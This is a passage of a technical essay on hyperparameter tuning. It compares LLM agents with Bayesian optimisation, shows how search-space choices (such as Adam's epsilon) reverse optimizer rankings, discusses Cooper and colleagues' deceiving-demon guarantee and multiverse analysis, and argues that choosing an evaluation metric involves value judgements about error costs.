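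An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones. Adding up the averages on five datasets, it found about 265 of the sought-after genes with true results and 270 with shuffled ones. Two smaller open models also did about as well with shuffled results, but simple statistical methods beat them in nine comparisons out of ten. The Claude agent found more genes than the best of those methods on three of the five datasets. Its prior knowledge of genes seems to have been enough for it to compete without learning anything from the experiment.

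Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and results about genes may not apply to hyperparameters. Evidence from newer systems is mixed. In *DASH* (2026), a language model that chose chemistry experiments one at a time improved as results came in but still did worse than a method that used a surrogate model. In *FGSS-BO* (2026), a language model keeps a running record of hypotheses about a cell-culture problem. When the researchers shuffled the results that fed this record, the final score fell by an average of 0.0275 over six runs, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.085 to a rise of 0.023. The record may therefore have helped a little or not at all. The rest of the program still received the true results, so this test was narrower than the one by Gupta and colleagues.

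In the autoresearch comparison, trials crashed when a configuration needed more memory than the graphics processor had. LLAMBO as first published takes earlier crashes into account when it predicts scores, yet 48 per cent of its trials crashed, against 56 per cent for random search and 11 per cent for TPE. The library version of LLAMBO withholds failed trials from the part that predicts scores, and 61 per cent of its trials crashed. The code-editing agent's crash rate was only 5 per cent when it used Opus 4.6. Stronger models may learn from crashes, or they may be able to predict which code will run out of memory. The experiment had no control with shuffled results, so we can't tell which.

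Another problem with these tests is that an agent may have read about the test itself. Researchers often try out search programs on standard mathematical functions whose lowest points are in textbooks. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) reports that models often recognised the function partway through a search, and the remaining distance to the best value then tended to fall by several orders of magnitude. Recognition helped much less when the researchers disguised the function by changing its scale and coordinates.

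*HapBO* (2026) measures how much a language model knows about real tuning problems before any trial. On HPOBench, a public collection of such problems, a blind first guess achieved 48 to 68 per cent of the possible improvement. Because the guesses fell well short of the best configurations, *HapBO* concludes that the model hadn't memorised the answers. Its method, which adds a language model's knowledge to Bayesian optimisation, also beat competing methods on an image-classification problem built for the study, which no model could have read about. This suggests that much of what language models know about tuning is general enough to be useful on new problems.

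### Studies that favour agents

Knowledge helps most when there are few trials. In *In-Context Meta-Learning with Large Language Models for Automated Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues gave each method ten models to train on each of 22 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. They then ranked each method's combined predictions against those of the human entrants and averaged the percentile ranks over the 22 competitions.

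| Method | Average percentile rank |
|---|---|
| Large AutoML search (not limited to ten models) | 77.7 |
| Language model shown good configurations from other competitions | 72.7 |
| Language model given only a description of the data | 70.4 |
| Ten random picks from the good configurations | 70.0 |
| HEBO, with the type of model picked at random each time | 65.7 |

Both versions of the language model beat HEBO, the winner of the 2020 competition, but ten trials give Bayesian optimisation very little to learn from. In the fourth row, picking at random from configurations that had worked on other competitions did almost as well as the version of the language model that had only the description. Those configurations came from the large AutoML searches, so the language model's best result also depended on trials that others had already run. The training data for the model, DeepSeek-R1, may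 also have included discussions of these public competitions.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a far larger experiment. Over 27 days, two agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 trials the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985, against 0.965 for a random search that started from scratch. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks real collisions above other clips. Most of the variation in scores came from the choice of architecture, above all the choice of a pre-trained network to process the frames. The best of the six options was a network trained on video, which a person familiar with the field might have guessed but random search could find only by chance.

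This comparison favors the agents. Li counts only the experiments that the agents ran after fixing some bugs, and they had already completed more than 7,000 others by then. Li acknowledges that the study's TPE search could choose only among configurations that the agents had already proposed, so it isn't an independent competitor. The scores are also hard to reconcile with Li's list of the best configurations, where the top one scores 0.9245. The study shows that agents can run a long search with little help, but it is weak evidence that they tune better than a conventional program.

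Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, ran a better-controlled study in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. They built an agent called Sara that has a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The agent can get predictions from the optimiser's surrogate model, accept or reject its proposals, narrow the search ranges or change the acquisition function. They ran each method ten times on three neural network tuning problems and gave every language model the same task description. The figures below are median distances from the best known score, so lower is better.

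| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread trials, no learning | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax, a conventional Bayesian optimiser | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara with GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Sara's advantage over Ax comes mostly in the early trials, because the agent begins where an experienced person would look. By the end, Brunzema and colleagues describe Sara, LLAMBO and Ax as very similar. When they removed the description and used disguised mathematical functions, LLAMBO was sometimes worse than unguided sampling. Sara still did about as well as Ax, so its surrogate keeps the search effective when the agent's knowledge doesn't help.

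Centaur did best in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, but here it did worse than evenly spread trials on two of the three problems. One explanation is that Centaur relies on CMA-ES, which typically needs many trials. A standard version of CMA-ES scored 78.7 in the 2020 competition, a little above random search. Another explanation is that each team knows its own method best. Centaur and Sara each won the test that their own inventors ran, much as Hoadley's ping-pong theorem would predict. Replacing the human tuner with an agent does not solve this problem, because people still design the comparison.

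Several studies now recommend dividing the work between language models and search algorithms. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), which tested language models on making code run faster, calls them strong at exploiting what they already know and weak at open-ended search. In *CoFEH*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) let a language model prepare the input columns, where it helps to know what "date of birth" means, and leave the hyperparameters to Bayesian optimisation, which they call the "gold standard" for tuning them. Their combination beat conventional and language-model methods on 28 public datasets. However, the gains from combining the two may be unreliable. In *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a hybrid of TPE and a language model had the best average over five runs on a mathematical function, but its results varied a lot between runs.

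### Habits learned from human text

Language models learned about tuning from people, most of whom tuned by hand, ran few trials and left many settings at their defaults. If a model has picked up these habits, letting it run the search may reintroduce human preferences that nobody stated.

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such habits. In it, agents tuned XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees one after another. The researchers varied the rule for accepting a change and told some of the agents to explore in different directions. All of the agents ended in the same region, which the paper calls "conventional", with trees five to seven levels deep and moderate regularisation. Most of the improvement came in the first round, before the agents had learned much from their own trials.

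The region may be conventional because it is good. An agent based on another company's model got stuck at about the same score, which the researchers take as a sign that the search space contained nothing better. But two models trained on much the same papers and forum posts could also overlook the same good settings. A long TPE search over the same space would help settle this, because TPE doesn't share the models' assumptions about how deep a tree should be.

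Ferreira and colleagues describe a smaller habit, rounding to powers of two. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed training on batches of 61 examples, and the language model changed this to 64. It also changed another value from 133,143 to 131,072. Programmers like powers of two because they suit the way graphics processors store data. The trial set a new best score, but the model had changed other settings as well. The language model ran 32 per cent of the trials in that search and accounted for 25 per cent of the improvements, so its changes were no more likely to improve the best score than CMA-ES's proposals.

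The program determines whether such a preference is recorded. LLMTuna has the model return its proposal as a list of settings, so the history contains every configuration and score but no reasons. A careful hand-tuner's log also lacks reasons. Sara's instructions require the agent to state what it believes before each trial, partly so that people can check its decisions. This is better than recording no reasons, but a stated reason may not be the real one. The agent that Gupta and colleagues tested also had to write a reflection on the results before each choice, and it chose just as well when the results were shuffled.

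An agent's runs are also harder to reproduce than a conventional program's. Brunzema and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same problem usually take different paths, and that the wording of the instructions noticeably affects the agent's behaviour. The instructions are therefore one more optimiser setting that somebody has to write. The model may also change. Gupta and colleagues repeated a published experiment with the same code and a model of the same name, but on one dataset they found 31.6 of the target genes, compared with the 60.7 originally reported. They suspect that the company had updated the model.

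In some ways an agent's habits are still less troublesome than a person's. Everyone who uses the same model gets roughly the same habits, so the result depends less on who is tuning. An agent can also compare two methods by tuning Y without having first spent three months on X, a comparison that Bergstra and colleagues said no person could make. But its guesses still depend on what its training data contained about Y. A popular method with thousands of tutorials will probably get better first guesses than one invented last month, so an agent that tunes both may favour the older method. Authors who tune by hand usually favour the method they have just invented.

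Researchers can measure this kind of bias more easily in an agent than in a person. They can ask the agent for a configuration before any trial, as *HapBO* does, or run the same search with and without a description of the task, as Brunzema and colleagues did. If papers reported the agent's first guess for each method next to its final configuration, readers could see how much of the choice came from the trials.

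## How far does the search space decide the result?

Before a search starts, someone has to choose which hyperparameters the program may change and give each one a range and a scale. Several teams have shown that comparisons between models become fairer when one program tunes all of them. Others have shown that changing the search space can erase or reverse the models' ranking, even when the program and the data stay the same.

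### What equal tuning found

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used Google's Vizier service to tune three designs of language model with the same number of parameters. These were the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997; the recurrent highway network, which was one year old; and NAS, named after neural architecture search, which came from a program that had tried thousands of designs and kept the best. Vizier could change the learning rate, how the parameters were divided between parts of the network, and four or five kinds of regularisation.

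The scores below are perplexities. A perplexity of 60 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as in a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are standard text collections, and the published results come from models of similar size.

| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | WikiText-2, equal tuning |
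|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained the best configurations with new random seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points on Penn Treebank, while the highway network improved by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly during development, which they call nearly unavoidable.

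Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. But *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion with a different training method and different regularisation. Its plain LSTM scored 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They gave seven kinds of GAN essentially the same architecture and tried 100 random configurations of each on four image datasets. They then retrained the best configuration of each model 50 times. The score measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is again better.

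No GAN was best on every dataset. One variant was clearly the best on photographs of celebrities, scoring 30.0 against the runner-up's 38.9 (lower is better), but it was the worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any newer variant consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. They also found that a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They therefore recommend reporting the range of best scores that a model reaches at each budget, which is close to what Bergstra and colleagues proposed in 2012.

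Both studies support the case for automation. Each model's inventors had tuned it themselves and reported progress, much of which disappeared when a neutral team ran the same search procedure on every model. But the neutral teams still chose which hyperparameters to search and over what ranges.

### No search space is neutral

According to *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Bayesian optimisation and similar methods give no guidance on how to build a search space. They replace the problem of finding good settings with that of finding a good space, which people still have to draw from "the mysterious well of expert intuition". The quality of the space matters most when computing time is short. Even when a script collects the hyperparameters automatically, as in the autoresearch comparison, somebody still has to set the ranges.

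Even when the search range is wide, someone must choose the scale on which its values are treated equally. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, only 0.9 per cent of uniform draws fall below 0.001, compared with a third of draws on a logarithmic scale. A search of 50 uniform draws has a 64 per cent chance of trying no value below 0.001. Someone whose model needs a learning rate of 0.0005 would then probably conclude that the model is poor.

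A logarithmic scale is a sensible default for learning rates, but it isn't neutral either. Momentum, another common hyperparameter, is the share of the previous training step that carries over into the next. People can write it in several ways, and each suggests a different "uniform" search. The table gives the share of draws that land between 0.99 and 0.999 when momentum ranges from 0 to 0.999.

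| What the program draws uniformly | Share of draws between 0.99 and 0.999 |
|---|---|
| The momentum $\gamma$ | 0.9% |
| The logarithm of $1-\gamma$ | 33% |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of past steps that still matter | 90% |

No search space is the correct one, because each amounts to a person's guess about where good values are likely to be, even if that person doesn't think of it as a guess.

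Searching the same space for two methods can still favor one of them. Choi, Shallue and colleagues point out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that hyperparameters with the same name may need different values in different methods, or have different units. For example, two popular versions of momentum look almost alike, but one tolerates larger values than the other.

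### How one grid made Adam look worse

The best-documented case concerns training algorithms, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training. (Researchers usually call them optimizers.) Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes each parameter in proportion to the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to that parameter. Heavy Ball adds momentum to SGD. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients:

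$$\text{step} = -\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is an average of recent gradients and $\hat v$ is an average of their squares. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and most people leave it at its default of $10^{-8}$.

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that SGD and Heavy Ball gave better results than methods like Adam, which adapt the step for each parameter. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated one of the experiments, training the image network VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They searched a grid of learning rates, each double the one before, left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and ran every configuration five times. They also found that Adam did worse than SGD and Heavy Ball.

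Once the grid also covered $\epsilon$, with values up to $10^{12}$, the accuracy gap between the three algorithms essentially disappeared.

Adam can approximate Heavy Ball whenever the search space includes very large values of $\epsilon$. At those values, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes almost no difference to the denominator, so the step is close to $-(\alpha/\epsilon)\,\hat m$, which is the Heavy Ball step with a rescaled learning rate. Cooper and colleagues say they were confident of the outcome before they ran the experiment.

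Wilson's team reported a reproducible result, with no arithmetic errors and nothing hidden, but their conclusion was too broad. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small $\epsilon$, might have still held when the grid changed.

Their second example needs no unusual values, only two grids that few readers would object to in a paper. They trained an LSTM on WikiText-2 with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov momentum, a closely related method, and tuned only the learning rate. They ran each algorithm ten times with each grid. Nesterov performed better with the grid 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, but Heavy Ball performed better with the grid 10, 20, 30, 40. Every value in the shorter grid is also in the longer one, so Nesterov's best learning rate was presumably one of the five that the shorter grid leaves out.

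Tests of statistical significance don't show whether a different search space would change the result. Repeating an experiment with new random seeds only shows how much the result varies within one search space. The confidence interval can be very narrow, and the ranking can still flip when somebody changes the grid. Cooper and colleagues also argue that statistics is the wrong tool for modelling the choice of space, because researchers don't draw their search spaces at random from a known distribution. The choice is better described as arbitrary than random, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects arbitrariness in machine learning with legal concerns about arbitrary decisions.

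### The deceiving demon

Cooper and colleagues wanted a way to tell when a conclusion is safe from this problem. They adapted Descartes's idea of an evil demon bent on deceiving him. Their demon can run as many hyperparameter searches as its time limit permits, with any allowed search space and any random seed, and erase the records it dislikes. We then draw our conclusions from the remaining records.

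The demon stands for the worst case, and Cooper and colleagues don't suggest that researchers behave like it. But an honest researcher who picks a grid out of habit may happen to pick the one the demon would have chosen, so a method that is safe against the demon is also safe against bad luck and wishful thinking.

They express this in modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is possible and what is necessary. Let $p$ be a statement such as "SGD does better than Adam". They write $\mathcal{B}p$ for "we conclude $p$", and $\Diamond_t\, p$ for "the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring about $p$ and takes time $t$ or less on average". The strategy can include repeating a search until it gives the desired result. A way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could lead us to either answer:

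$$\Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}p \ \wedge\ \Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}\neg p$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg p$ means "not $p$". The CIFAR-10 example fits this definition because one grid leads to $p$ and the other to $\neg p$.

The logic suggests a remedy. A cautious reader, written $\mathcal{B}_*$, accepts $p$ only if the records support it and the demon could not have made them support the opposite:

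$$\mathcal{B}_*\, p \ \equiv\ \mathcal{B}p \ \wedge\ \neg\Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}\neg p$$

No demon with time $t$ can deceive the cautious reader by leading them to $p$ on some occasions and to $\neg p$ on others. The cautious reader accepts $p$ only if the demon cannot make an ordinary reader conclude $\neg p$. They accept $\neg p$ only if an ordinary reader did conclude $\neg p$, which means the demon can bring that about, so the two conditions can't both hold.

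The rule has two drawbacks. Applying it requires knowing what every allowed search could produce, which is usually impractical. It also protects us by having us conclude nothing when two reasonable search spaces give opposite answers. Cooper and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers only consistency, not which algorithm is really better.

### A random search with a guarantee

They also designed a practical procedure in which the researcher runs $R$ separate groups of $K$ random trials, instead of just one group, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it.

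Running $R$ groups of trials instead of one takes the honest researcher $R$ times as much computation, but the increase is far larger for the demon. Suppose each group has a 30 per cent chance of supporting the wrong conclusion. With one group, the demon needs about three attempts on average. With ten, all ten must support the wrong conclusion in the same attempt, which has a probability of $0.3^{10}$, or about one in 169,000.

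The guarantee depends on a condition about the distributions from which the search may draw its configurations. For any two allowed distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, and any region $A$ of the search space, the chance of landing in $A$ must not differ by more than a fixed factor $e^{\gamma}$. The procedure is then safe against a demon with time $t$ if

$$R \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

If time is counted in trials, the allowed distributions differ by at most about 10 per cent ($\gamma = 0.1$), and each group has ten trials, then 165 groups, or 1,650 trials, are enough to resist a demon that can run 100,000. The number of trials needed grows only with the square root of the number the demon can run.

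The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, a logarithmic scale is about 145 times as likely as a uniform one to produce a given value at the bottom of the range. By the formula, protecting against the same demon would then take more than six trillion groups of ten trials. If one distribution leaves out values that another includes, no finite $\gamma$ exists and the theorem doesn't apply. This happened with Adam, where one search space fixed $\epsilon$ and the other varied it. The guarantee is useful only when people already agree on roughly where to search, so it doesn't help with most disputes about search spaces.

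Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version on the CIFAR-10 problem. To choose a range for Adam's $\epsilon$, they tried powers of ten from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$ and kept moving the range towards the best results, ending with $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. They then ran 200 random trials with each training algorithm. A program drew 11 records at random, took a majority verdict and repeated this 10,000 times. About 79 per cent of the verdicts were that SGD is not better than Adam, and about 83 per cent that Heavy Ball is not.

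The level of agreement the researcher requires determines whether this counts as a conclusion. At 75 per cent, both statements pass. At 80 per cent, only the one about Heavy Ball does, and at 90 per cent, neither does. Somebody has to choose this threshold too, although readers can apply their own to the percentages.

Judging by the published logs, the search space still seems to have influenced these verdicts. Adam's trials came from the narrowed range, and all 200 scored between 91.0 and 92.2 per cent. Heavy Ball's learning rates ran from 0 to 1 and its momentum from 0.5 to 1, and many of its trials scored 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Its best trial scored 92.44 per cent and Adam's best 92.14, so comparing the best trials would put Heavy Ball slightly ahead. A procedure that compares many ordinary trials favours Adam, partly because Adam's search space contained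 no bad configurations.

### Rankings that change with the space

Choi and colleagues had found the same problem two years earlier on a wider set of tasks. They suggest that the search space "may be the single most important factor" behind the rankings of training algorithms in recent papers. To test this, they reproduced the rankings from the study by Wilson and colleagues and from one by Schneider and colleagues, then let the search vary more hyperparameters.

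| Task | Tuning only the initial learning rate | Tuning the other settings as well |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Adam worse than SGD and momentum | No difference |
| Small image network on CIFAR-100 | Adam worse than momentum | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |
| LSTM on *War and Peace* | SGD slightly better than both | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |

SGD is the momentum optimizer with its momentum coefficient set to zero, and Adam can imitate the momentum optimizer when $\epsilon$ is very large. With good enough tuning, a more general algorithm can therefore never do worse than its special cases. When a study finds that the general algorithm does worse, the search space must have left out the necessary values or the budget must have been too small to find them.

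By this argument, we can know the results of some comparisons before running an experiment, but only if tuning is unlimited. Practitioners also need to know how much tuning each algorithm needs. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, 10 to 100 trials per task were enough for the more general algorithms to match or beat the simpler ones every time. Sometimes the difference was large. On one language task, Adam reached the same result as SGD in a quarter as many training steps.

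Choi and colleagues also found that no single value of $\epsilon$ worked best everywhere. Across four tasks, the best values spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, NAdam, a variant of Adam, did best with $\epsilon$ at 9,475. It reached 77.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.5 per cent for the best published result with momentum under comparable conditions. Leaving $\epsilon$ at its default is therefore a choice that affects how optimizers rank, and Choi and colleagues argue that studies that do this should have to defend it.

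Choi and colleagues also relied on human judgment to set their own search spaces. They ran initial trials over a fairly large space for each algorithm, used the results to pick the final space, and started again when they had picked badly. They admit that prior experience informed their first guesses and that the effort involved is hard to measure. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a later comparison of training algorithms, notes that they set these spaces by hand for each algorithm and each problem. It looks instead for algorithms that do well when nobody knows good ranges in advance. A specialist with time to refine the ranges and a newcomer with a deadline need different comparisons, which may favor different algorithms.

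### Reporting many spaces at once

If a result depends on choices that could reasonably have been different, researchers could try the alternatives and report all the results. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 by re-analysing a disputed study of whether women's menstrual cycles affect their political preferences. They ran the analysis under every combination of reasonable choices and found that the claimed effect depended heavily on details such as the definition of "single". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposed similarly reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameter values.

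Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, developed a procedure for carrying out the proposal. Trying every combination of choices would take too long, so they fit a Gaussian process to past trials, as in Bayesian optimisation. But their acquisition function picks the trial that most reduces total uncertainty over the search space, whether or not it is likely to score well. The fitted model shows where in the space each conclusion holds.

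One study tested its search method by tuning two hyperparameters of a classifier that labels breast tumours benign or malignant. An ordinary search suggested one small region of good settings. With the same number of trials, the study's method showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where almost any value of one hyperparameter works if the other changes with it.

Bell and colleagues also used the method on a dispute about batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment of the model during training. Several papers had reported that large batches make a model worse on new data, and others had found ways to avoid this. Bell and colleagues varied batch size and learning rate together in three kinds of network. On both CIFAR-10 and a harder version with 100 classes, accuracy held up as long as the two rose together. Studies that fix the learning rate and studies that scale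 it can therefore disagree about large batches and both be right. On a third collection of images, none of the networks learned anything useful, so they could not test the pattern there.

Bell and colleagues' analysis of Adam and SGD shows the limits of the approach. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$, and recorded the difference in accuracy between the two algorithms. The learning rate explained about 99 per cent of the variation and $\epsilon$ almost none, which seems to contradict Choi and Cooper. But the values of $\epsilon$ that made Adam match its rivals in Cooper and colleagues' experiment were at least $10^{10}$, far outside this range. Bell and colleagues also gave Adam and SGD the same learning rate in each comparison, a practice that Choi and colleagues criticise. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a more extensive search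 might find some benefit from $\epsilon$, though they expect it to be small.

A multiverse analysis also needs a person to decide which alternatives are reasonable, but it improves on a single grid because it shows the range of conditions behind each conclusion. For example, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-analyses a social science study under 960 combinations of choices, including which type of model to train and which statistical test to apply.

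### Does the space matter more than the search?

Neural architecture search (NAS) offers evidence that the search space can decide the result. A NAS program chose among thousands of candidate designs by their scores on Penn Treebank, and its winner beat the best human designs of the time. Melis and colleagues then tuned a handful of ordinary settings on the LSTM, a design from 1997, and beat the NAS winner by 1.4 points on Penn Treebank and 3.9 on WikiText-2. On Penn Treebank, the tuning improved the LSTM by more than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs they compared. The search had therefore explored choices that mattered less than the settings outside it. This is a single case, and Melis and colleagues tested only a one-layer version of the NAS design on these two datasets, so a deeper one might have done better.

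Other results support this. Feurer and colleagues got most of their improvement in auto-sklearn by shortening the list of algorithms, and much less from changing how the program searched it. Lucic and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation gave results comparable to those of random search on their GANs, but say that a carefully tuned version would have taken too much computation to try. Once Choi and colleagues had settled on good final search spaces, even nearly random draws from them did well, and they noticed afterwards that, in many cases, fewer than 20 trials would have given about the same result.

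Melis and colleagues restricted each hyperparameter of one LSTM to between 15 and 25 per cent of its full range, centred on the best value, and found that the vast majority of configurations in that region scored within 3.0 points of the best one. Results got worse quickly when they widened the ranges. Someone who already knew the region could have picked a configuration from it at random and still beaten the published LSTMs.

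The search method matters more when the space is large or poorly chosen. Vizier found that region in about 1,500 trials, while a grid with five values for each of the six hyperparameters would need $5^6 = 15{,}625$ trials. In the 2020 competition, where every program received the same spaces, the winner was far more efficient than random search. A good search program makes a vague search space less harmful, but it cannot find a configuration outside that space.

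### What researchers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to publish the search space. Choi and colleagues printed their final spaces and the earlier ones they had abandoned. Publishing a space lets readers work out why two studies disagree, though it doesn't make the space better. The conflict over $\epsilon$ is easy to resolve only because Bell's team and Cooper's team both stated their ranges. Researchers would also have to say how they arrived at the space, including any range they widened after a disappointing result.

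Researchers can also check whether the best values lie at the edge of the search space. Choi and colleagues confirmed that the best values lay away from the boundaries of every space. Cooper and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, extending each range until performance gets worse, which catches some cases that the first check misses. In Bell's range, $\epsilon$ made almost no difference, so its best value could easily have fallen in the middle and passed the first check. Under the stricter rule, the team would have had to keep raising $\epsilon$ until accuracy fell. A program could apply this rule without human judgement, but it would still need a starting point and some limit on how far to go, and it might stop at a dip in performance when better values lay beyond it.

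The search space can also be learned from earlier tasks. Lucic and colleagues used their wide search on pictures of clothes to pick narrower ranges, then ran 50 trials within those ranges on each image dataset. The ranges carried over well for some GANs but not for others. Reusing a single configuration is riskier. When Melis and colleagues trained an LSTM on WikiText-2 with the settings that were best for Penn Treebank, it scored 76.3, worse than the 65.9 it reached after tuning on WikiText-2 itself. When the space is learned this way, the result depends on whoever selected the earlier tasks, as it does with auto-sklearn's stored configurations, and the ranges may suit older methods better than new ones.

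The last option is to make the space so wide that nobody could call it biased, and to run more trials. Choi and colleagues found that rankings became more stable as tuning became more thorough. However, the number of trials needed grows quickly as the space widens. In Franceschi and colleagues' example, where three hyperparameters matter and half of each range is good, random search needs 23 trials. Cooper and colleagues' first range for $\epsilon$ spans 24 powers of ten. If all three ranges were that wide and the good values in each covered only two powers of ten, random search would need about 5,200 trials for the same chance of success. Choi and colleagues avoided most of these extra trials by searching widely first and then using their judgement to narrow the ranges. Other teams can rerun both searches from the published spaces, but they can't reproduce the judgement used to narrow the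 ranges.

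## Who decides what counts as the best model?

Two teams that search the same space with the same program can end up with different models if they use different scores. The program looks for the configuration with the best score, whatever the score measures. Whoever chooses the score therefore decides which mistakes matter most, even if they accept the software's default.

### The most accurate model may not be the best one

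Suppose a hospital wants a model to identify patients with a serious disease. It tests two candidates on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Model A misses 30 of the ill patients and raises 20 false alarms, so it makes 50 mistakes and its accuracy is 95 per cent. Model B misses 10 and raises 60 false alarms, so it makes 70 mistakes and its accuracy is 93 per cent. A search that maximises accuracy would return A.

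But B finds 20 more of the ill patients, at the price of 40 more unnecessary follow-up tests. Suppose a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm. The total cost of A's mistakes is then $30c + 20$, and the total cost of B's is $10c + 60$. B is the better model whenever

$$30c + 20 > 10c + 60, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 2$$

Maximising accuracy amounts to setting $c = 1$, which treats overlooking a cancer as no worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Few doctors would agree with that. The philosopher Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, adds that when a disease is rare, a model that calls every patient healthy can have a very high accuracy. In this hospital, such a model would be 90 per cent accurate.

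Other measures exist for data in which one class is rare, but these can disagree too. The F1 score, which combines the share of ill patients that the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, slightly favors A (0.74 to 0.72). Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients that the model gets right, clearly favors B (0.92 to 0.84). Because this hospital's data contain nine healthy patients for every ill one, balanced accuracy in effect counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how much harm a miss does.

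The hospital can put off choosing $c$ if its model gives each patient a probability $p$ of being ill. Not flagging the patient then has an expected cost of $cp$, and flagging them has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the hospital should flag anyone for whom

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The threshold is a half if $c$ is 1, a third if $c$ is 2 and a tenth if $c$ is 9. Scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* shows that users can move the threshold after training. The search could then look for the model with the best probabilities, and each hospital could set its own threshold. Someone still has to decide how to score the probabilities. A score averaged over all patients may favour a model that gives near-certain probabilities for the obvious cases over one that is better at telling a 5 per cent risk from a 15 per cent risk, which a hospital with a threshold of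 a tenth needs to do.

### Is this choice part of the science?

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of acting on a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. Karaca traces the modern debate to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. They never have complete evidence for a hypothesis, he argued, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only supply probabilities and leave the decision to others. A doctor about to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine contains no active polio virus than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, so a single verdict of "safe" cannot suit both.

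Moving the threshold after training follows Jeffrey's division of labour. Karaca thinks this division often fails in machine learning because people build error costs into the training. In his example, a bank trains a model to approve or reject loans and, like Hand's lender, has to weigh good customers turned away against bad ones accepted. A risk-taking bank and a cautious one will get different models from the same data, and the data can't show which bank is right.

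Karaca's argument is about how training sets a model's parameters, and he explicitly leaves hyperparameters aside. But it applies at least as well to the outer loop, where the search uses the score to choose between finished models. He does call that choice "epistemically unforced", meaning that evidence alone does not settle it. With more test patients, the hospital could better estimate how often A and B make each kind of mistake, but not how bad each kind is.

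Karaca also argues that part of the process is free of social values. Once people have chosen the test data and the measure, anyone who counts A's misses will get 30. This seems right, and it limits the critics' case against automation. He is less convincing when he says that people can choose a suitable measure on purely epistemic grounds, for example by preferring F1 when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy also allows for rare classes, but it ranks the other model higher.

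It also matters whose losses count. In Karaca's account, the modeller works from the risk attitude of the model's users, such as the bank. A reliable applicant whom the bank turns away also loses something, but that loss affects the search only if the bank decides to include it.

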